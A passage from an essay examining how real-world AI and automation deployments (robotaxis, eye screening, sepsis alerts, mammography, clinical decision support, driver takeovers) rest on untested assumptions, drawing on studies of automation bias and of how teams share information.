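Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as people do, whereas Waymo believes its corrected cars do better than people. To settle this, researchers would need to know how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and how often each one passes it. Koopman observes that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, where public schools recorded six violations, somebody had to notice them. A city may therefore have no reports because its robotaxis drive carefully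 or because nobody is recording violations.

Crashes are much better documented. Waymo's latest analysis covers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It finds 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That works out to roughly 185 injury crashes where about 1,025 would be expected. The analysis measures crashes per mile, compares them with human crash rates on surface streets, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large to explain away easily.

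A reader of Koopman's article made the fair objection that if robotaxis prevent many deaths and injuries overall, it may be acceptable for them to do worse in a few rare situations. That would be a strong argument if the only choices were to keep the robotaxis as they are or remove them. But Waymo can also keep them and correct the assumption about school buses, which it has been trying to do.

The crash record also does not capture either of the problems described here, because an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late is not a crash, and neither is a car passing a school bus without hitting anybody. A long record is also evidence about the software that produced it, and that software changes. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release introduced the school bus fault. While a human driver's bad habit endangers the people on one route, that single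 update put the same fault in every car in the fleet.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Clinical researchers can often count ordinary cases, because clinics keep a record of each patient whether or not anything goes wrong. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, was one of the first detailed studies of modern AI in working clinics. They visited 11 clinics, watched the screening and interviewed nurses.

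Before the AI system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist, whose reply could take weeks. The system could assess a photograph within minutes, and in earlier tests on stored photographs it had been about as accurate as specialists. To avoid errors, its designers had made it reject any photograph that was not clear enough. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%.

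Many of the rejected pictures came from rooms that were too bright. A patient's pupils need to be wide open for a good photograph, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see a healthy eye.

Rejections also affected patients in ways that a test on stored photographs cannot show. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose picture the system rejected had to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Rejecting doubtful pictures as a precaution is safe and fair only if patients can easily follow up on a referral, and a nurse at one of these clinics could have told the designers at the outset that this was difficult.

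The researchers changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. In a larger study that followed, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The AI detected 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease, and specialists reading the same pictures detected 85%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it.

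The first study explains why the system struggled, and the second measures its accuracy on usable images. Neither included similar clinics without the AI for comparison, so they cannot show whether the AI reduced blindness. The 21% figure is still more informative than most robotaxi figures because it is a share of a known total.

### A sepsis alarm in an American hospital

Epic, an American company whose electronic record system is used by hundreds of hospitals, offered them a model much like the hypothetical sepsis alarm. Many hospitals adopted it before any outside group had published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, run on past data from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

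They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied:

- The model gave an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It gave no alert for 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67%.
- About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one.
- Only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7%, received an alert when their clinicians had not already given antibiotics in time.

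The last figure is the best guide to what the alarm could add, since an alert changes little for a patient who is already being treated. Wong and colleagues also found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its documentation.

Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. If that tuning is necessary, the product's safety rested on the strong assumption that each of hundreds of hospitals had people with the time and skill to do it.

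In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a later study by several Michigan researchers, Kamran and colleagues (2024) noted that some of the data the model used, such as orders for tests and drugs, exist because a doctor already suspects an infection. The model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and it did little better than guessing when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

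Anyone who relied on the model for an early warning assumed that the record contains signs of sepsis before staff notice it. A doctor or nurse who knows when and why colleagues order blood cultures is well placed to question that assumption. A data scientist who sees only the table of past results might reasonably treat an order for antibiotics as another useful input.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, made it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Both Michigan studies measured predictions at a single hospital system, so results elsewhere could have been better or worse. Neither measured what happened to patients, and even a weak alarm may have helped some hospitals if it made staff pay more attention to sepsis.

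### Mammography in Sweden

A randomised trial can test how people and an AI system work together, including assumptions about people that nobody has written down. The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

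The investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the normal procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist examined mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two examined those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on high-risk images.

The danger of this design is that a radiologist who sees a low score might look less carefully, and no second person will look at all. Laboratory studies have measured this kind of reliance on AI, but it takes a trial like this one to find out whether the harm from it outweighs the software's help in a busy screening unit.

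| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. In interim results, the AI procedure had reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the most important measure here, because they include those the radiologists missed. The 12% difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The trial aimed to show that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse, and it did. If radiologists did become careless about low scores, the effect was too small to cancel out the benefits.

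The trial needed so many women because few of them develop cancer between screenings. Despite its size, it tested one AI system in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with newly trained radiologists would be assuming that the results apply to them too, which the trial did not test.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult uses a language model from OpenAI to check clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its developers combined field observation with a comparison group. Korom and colleagues (2025), from Penda Health and OpenAI, describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

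An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. That design assumed that clinicians know when they might be wrong, but the people most in need of advice are often the least likely to ask. Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for something the clinician may want to look at, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician has to read about before continuing.

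Penda then randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without the tool. The software still checked each visit for clinicians without the tool but hid the results from them, so the researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning.

At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, which suggests that clinicians who saw the warnings mostly carried on as before. The team had assumed that a clinician who reads a good warning will act on it. When this didn't happen, they recruited colleagues to show clinicians how to use the tool, gave people feedback on their own figures and recognised those who used it well. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The clinicians were also becoming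 more familiar with AI Consult, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

The main study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 of them and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If the researchers had stopped before the coaching began, they might have concluded that the advice was of little use. Only watching and interviewing clinicians, as in Thailand, would have shown why they ignored the warnings but not how many errors the improved version prevented.

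Penda's team of clinicians, managers and software developers noticed and corrected two false assumptions about users. There was no comparison team without clinicians, so the study does not show how much the mix of professions contributed. The benefit to patients is also uncertain. When staff followed up after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

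## Experiments on users: whether people behave as designers assume

Researchers can give doctors wrong advice about invented patients to see whether they notice, which a hospital cannot do with real ones. Because the researchers know the right answer to every case, they can test assumptions about users directly. Many AI designs make at least one of three such assumptions: that a capable model makes its user capable, that a person checking the system will catch its errors, and that a person can take over when the system alerts them.

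### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The first assumption failed clearly in a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the symptoms might indicate.

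The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Model alone | People with a model | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
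| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | A little under half |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

The "little under half" is calculated from the paper's finding that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. People with a medically knowledgeable model therefore did worse on this measure than people with a search engine.

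The models almost always named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but the transcripts show that they did so in only about 69% of conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants also had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, which is barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

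The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Developers could easily have missed these problems, because the models usually passed a standard set of medical exam questions on the same conditions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but how well they did on a scenario bore no relation to how well people did on it.

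All three models are well out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher when tested alone but are unsure whether users will benefit. A model that asks better questions could draw out some of the symptoms users left out, though users would still have to recognise good advice. The participants also had a written description of their symptoms, whereas somebody in real pain might describe them less clearly or try harder to get the right answer.

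Doctors have had a similar difficulty. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. The physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

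More recent tools have helped doctors more. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the paper's figures, the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time on a subset of the same questions, so physicians still didn't get the full benefit of its answers. They also changed some of their own correct answers to wrong ones.

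### Wrong advice and the human checker

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the classic account, reviews the experiments on this bias and on complacency, which the NTSB described in Uber's operator. It explains both largely through attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and the automated task competes with manual ones, which describes a ward nurse's work fairly well.

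*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
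|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, because they include no comparison with radiologists working without suggestions. Other researchers made such a comparison in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and found that incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

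The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether wrong advice from a language model still does harm when doctors are free to ignore it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

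In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others had found the same weakness in an experiment with 758 management consultants. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on most tasks. But the researchers had chosen one task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, and on that task consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

People who agree with a wrong machine may have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone does not show automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some, chosen at random. When its leading suggestions were wrong, doctors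 gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the display, and in a study this small, it could also be chance. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the assistant's manufacturer.

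A tool can therefore improve average accuracy and still lead some users into error. The balance depends on how often each kind of case occurs, as Chanda and colleagues' figures show:

- In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the model right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64% of them.
- In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model wrong. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 35% of them.

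Physicians gained because the model could correct them in far more cases than it could mislead them. If they kept switching at these rates, the gain would disappear once the cases where it could mislead them were about 1.8 times as common as those where it could correct them. This could happen if a hospital used the tool on patients for whom the model is much less accurate. The claim that physicians do better with the tool therefore depends on an assumption about data as well as one about physicians.

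Human checkers sometimes do catch a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model from Google. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up). A cardiologist supervising the model usually caught them, and the resulting assessments had fewer errors overall. In one case, the model described a feature of a heart scan that nobody had recorded. A cardiologist can check this against the scan report in seconds, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look again at the same ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A designer who relies on a human checker should therefore ask what evidence the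 checker will have besides the machine's answer.

### Taking over from an automated car

Some cars drive themselves until they approach a limit, such as missing lane markings, and then ask the driver to take over. The time between the request and the limit is called the time budget. Designers have to assume that drivers can take over within that time, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would correct the stabiliser and Uber assumed that its operator would brake.

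Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within experiments show what made the difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
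|---|---|
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

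Drivers take longer to take over when they are given more time. The 19.79-second average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Takeover times therefore depend on when drivers choose to take over as well as how quickly they can, so a slow average is not necessarily dangerous.

A fast average takeover time can still be unsafe, because the slowest drivers matter most. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 3.52 seconds on average to take over in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, about one driver in 100 would take more than 7 seconds and one in 1,000 more than 9. An allowance of 5 seconds, though well above the average, would be too short for roughly one driver in ten. *Transition from automated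 to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes the same point about its own averages, describing collisions as outliers in the distribution.

Response time is also a poor measure of how well the driver responds. Researchers commonly record a response once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel, so a driver who swerves into the next lane without looking can have a short takeover time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that short time budgets tend to produce quick but poor takeovers, partly because drivers overreact. Longer budgets help up to a point, after which drivers may treat the request as a false alarm. According to two earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted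 driver, and 10 seconds is probably enough.

Almost all of these experiments used driving simulators. Liang and colleagues compare them with records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. Manufacturers' cars at the time were mostly test vehicles with trained drivers whose job was to intervene. Owners watching a film would probably be much slower, so the comparison does not show that simulators overstate takeover times for all drivers.

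### Remedies that researchers have tested

Human factors specialists can suggest many ways to make people rely on a machine appropriately. Experiments have shown that some sensible suggestions do little.

The clearest example is the assumption that users will notice bad reasons if a system shows them. A JAMA study of about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants found that explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Later evidence is mixed at best. In two of the 57 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, clinicians relied on the AI to the same extent despite added explanations or changes to their workflow. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that having a model reason at greater length did not restore the benefits that physicians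 lost when its answers were biased.

Citations can help physicians correct their own mistakes, but they can also lead physicians to accept a model's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When the model was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought a source supported the model, and 92% of the time if they did not. The last two percentages come from 23 and 25 decisions, respectively. A convincing wrong answer could also make a source seem more supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

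Training has not solved the problem by itself. All 44 physicians in the trial with planted errors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and the errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped a little or not at all. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded from older experiments that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Penda Health's coaching in Nairobi did change behaviour, but it taught clinicians to act on good warnings, which is a different skill from rejecting bad advice.

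Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer appears to reduce deference. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both physicians and members of the public deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before deciding. But answering first protects people only partially. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues always recorded their own answer first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer.

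Better evidence supports displaying uncertainty. The researchers who ran the trial with 44 physicians later tested it as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice on three. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a percentage and a traffic light showing how likely the advice on each case was to be right. Those who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

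The ratings came from three other language models, so physicians received extra information as well as a reminder to be careful. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself, because they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. If they do, the light might be green when the physician most needs a warning. The next trial should use ChatGPT's own errors.

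A remedy should not simply make people distrustful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also describes clinicians who dismissed useful alerts, and others whose trust collapsed after they saw a machine err, even when it was performing as well as expected. Researchers therefore need to measure how often people accept good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice.

The most useful changes for takeovers are simple. Drivers respond sooner to a sound or vibration than to a light alone, and sooner when their hands are free. Adding more signals does not always help. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers talking on the phone took 2.11 seconds with a visual and audible alert and 2.22 seconds when the car added vibration. Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget for each driver and situation by predicting the takeover time and adding a margin, but they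 say this needs further research. It would also add a new assumption, that the car can predict which drivers will be slow.

A team with a human factors specialist is more likely to think of these remedies, but the specialist's advice is also an assumption until someone tests it. For example, anyone who had recommended explanations based on common sense would have been wrong about half the time.

### Conditions a laboratory leaves out

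Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in most working systems. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the later suggestions. The experiments may understate the danger, because frequent errors may put participants on their guard, and a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions over several months has had much longer to become complacent than a radiologist who has seen ten. They may also overstate it, because a doctor with a real patient has more reason to check, and can order a test or ask a colleague.

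Pressure from the organisation is just as hard to reproduce. The doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study worked from home, with instructions to find a quiet place where nobody would interrupt them. Their consultations took 10.7% longer on average with the assistant. In a clinic with 20 appointments a day, the extra time would equal about two more appointments. If a manager did not allow for it, doctors would have to save the time elsewhere, and checking the assistant's advice would be easy to cut.

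Takeover experiments have a similar gap. The one-second improvement at the second takeover comes from drivers who had practised earlier in the same experiment, whereas an owner might receive a takeover request once in several months. Tiredness probably matters too, but Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because many papers did not record them.

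## Experiments on teams: whether mixed groups find and use more information

A ward nurse may know that colleagues often enter patients' readings late. That knowledge improves a sepsis alarm only if the nurse tells the engineers and they act on it, and putting the nurse on the team guarantees neither. Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on groups whose members each know something the others don't. The results suggest that assembling the right people is not enough.

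### Choosing a student president

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the first of these experiments. Students at Miami University read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best only in the sense of having the most attributes that other students had rated as good.

In some groups of four, every member read everything. In others, the researchers split the facts so that each member got a misleading selection:

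| Candidate | Good points in total | Bad points in total | Good points each member read | Bad points each member read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each member read a different two of A's good points, so the four of them together knew all eight. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because only somebody who combines the members' facts can see which option is best. The experiment went as follows:

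1. The researchers warned all the students that other members of their group might have different information.
2. Each student read the descriptions, privately noted a preferred candidate, handed the descriptions back and wrote down everything they remembered.
3. The four members met, discussed the candidates and chose one.
4. Each student again noted a preference and wrote down what they remembered.

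In a third version, the researchers also distributed C's bad points differently, so that half of each group would lean towards B and half towards C. They expected the disagreement to lead members to share more of the facts they had.

| | Everyone read everything | Facts split, members lean to B | Facts split, members divided between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
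| Students who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Only 7 of the 38 groups with split facts chose A, and discussion slightly reduced A's support. If these groups had pooled their facts, they would have done about as well as the fully informed groups. Disagreement did not help. All seven groups that chose A included at least two members who already preferred it, so there is little sign that one person with the right facts won over three others.

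### Why facts stay with the person who knows them

Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If all four know a fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If only one member knows it, the chance is 30%.

A multidisciplinary team might add a nurse to a group of engineers because the nurse knows things they don't, but those are the facts a discussion is most likely to miss. The earlier worked example of an engineer and a human factors specialist assumed that every finding at least came up for discussion.

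Early preferences also shape the discussion, since people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already favour. Of the 47 groups in which one candidate started with the most support, 43 chose that candidate. In groups where the facts were split among members, students remembered more of the winner's good points after the meeting than before, though most of them had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, which other members could have told them.

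Later experiments found that almost half of groups would still miss the best option even if members shared every fact, because people judge new facts in light of the choice they have already made. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, also list information overload among the causes reported in earlier research.

The basic finding has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden profile studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them. If this compares probabilities, groups that succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed 10% of the time with split facts. If it is a ratio of odds, which is common in meta-analyses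 of yes-or-no outcomes, they would succeed about 33% of the time.

Design teams probably have some advantages over these groups. A nurse has years of experience, whereas the students had only a page of facts that they had just read and handed back. Listing hazards is also easier than choosing a candidate, because one member can add an item without anybody else changing their mind. But the team eventually has to decide whether the alarm is safe enough to switch on, which, like choosing a candidate, means choosing between options when the relevant facts are spread among several people.

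### What helps people share

Groups share more information when members know who is expert in what. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, recommends making members aware of each other's expertise and asking them to recall relevant information before the meeting. Multidisciplinary teams have an advantage here because job titles roughly indicate what each member knows. A title can be too rough a guide, though, as it was for the FAA board chairs who did not really understand what their human factors specialists could contribute.

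How well group members know each other also seems to matter. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports an experiment in which groups of three tried to identify the suspect in a crime. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to be right. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups of three acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did best. Two acquaintances and a stranger resemble two engineers with a visiting nurse, although the stranger in the experiment did not come from another profession. This suggests that an expert panel whose members have never met would have more trouble using what only one of them knows than a panel with some members who know each other.

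Another technique is devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the favoured option. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used it made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the facts point members more strongly towards the wrong option.

Making the group bigger is a less reliable remedy. The heart rate paper notes that larger groups talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on what everybody knows, but don't necessarily bring out more facts that only one person knows. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, studied online discussions with up to 32 participants and found that larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble resolving misunderstandings. People in medium-sized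 discussions performed best.

### Diversity and performance across 615 reports

Hidden profile experiments show how groups handle facts that a researcher gives them, but not whether teams of people with different backgrounds do better at their jobs. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They searched in 13 languages and set their main hypotheses and methods in advance.

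They express each result as a correlation, which is 0 if diversity and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. They decided beforehand to treat any correlation under 0.1 as too small to matter in practice.

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Average correlation | Range covering about 80% of underlying correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
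| Cognitive | Level of education, type of degree | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | Length of service, job function | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

Job-related diversity has the highest average correlation with team performance, but at 0.042 it is still tiny. If both measures follow a bell curve, a team with above-average diversity has a 51.3% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

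A multidisciplinary team falls under two rows of the table, because differences in job function count as job-related and differences in degree count as cognitive. Both had statistically significant positive correlations with performance, each below 0.1. Diversity in age, ethnicity and personal values had no significant correlation. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that function and degree reflect distinct bodies of knowledge, while the others have more to do with social identity. That explanation is consistent with the case for mixing professions, but it does not fully explain why diversity in gender and length of service also had positive correlations.

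Some conditions made the relationship more positive:

- In research and development teams, the average correlation across all kinds of diversity was 0.058, compared with 0.020 in other teams.
- Where the outcome was creativity or innovation, it was 0.056, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes.
- Job-related and cognitive diversity had a more positive relationship with performance when the work required more education or expertise.
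- Diversity had a more positive relationship with performance in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. The researchers used this as a rough substitute for how widely teams share authority, which few reports had recorded.

Designing a safety-critical system is expert work, and much of it is research and development, so the more favourable figures are probably the relevant ones, though they are still small. The effect of task complexity mostly disappeared when the researchers analysed all their planned conditions together. They could not test psychological safety, meaning whether members feel able to speak up without being punished, because too few reports had measured it. Psychological safety may be the most important condition for a nurse working among engineers.

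### How a small average could hide a large effect

A supporter of mixed teams can fairly object that these averages are weak evidence about how well teams find hazards. About 43% of the results concern top management teams, and many studies judged such teams by their company's finances, even though a company can make money for years with a hazard in its product.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If mixing professions correlated at 0.40 with performance in one of 20 settings, perhaps searching for hazards, and at 0.02 in the other 19, the average would be about 0.04, close to the figure for job-related diversity.

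A broad measure of performance can also make an effect look smaller. Suppose diversity had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of hazards a team finds, and finding hazards had a correlation of 0.1 with the company's profits. If diversity affected profits in no other way, its correlation with profits would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so a researcher who looked only at profits would see almost no effect.

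But these numbers are invented, and other invented numbers could give the same average with no effect on hazard finding, or a harmful one. The range for job-related diversity extends down to −0.15, so mixing does seem to hurt in some settings. The assumption that hazard analysis is one of the favourable exceptions is untested, and researchers would have to count the hazards that mixed and single-discipline teams find to test it.

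### Imagining that the project has failed

Researchers have come closer to counting hazards in tests of the premortem, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Members individually write down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

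Writing alone and taking turns should help with hidden profiles, because a reason gets listed even if only one person has thought of it. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for military planners, and a previously silent member pointed out that it would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. The team had been relying on an unstated assumption about computing power that at least one member knew was false.

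The evidence for the exercise is weaker than its popularity suggests, as Collins explains in *The premortem*. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. Klein's article cites this as showing that they were 30% better at correctly identifying reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all have been far-fetched.

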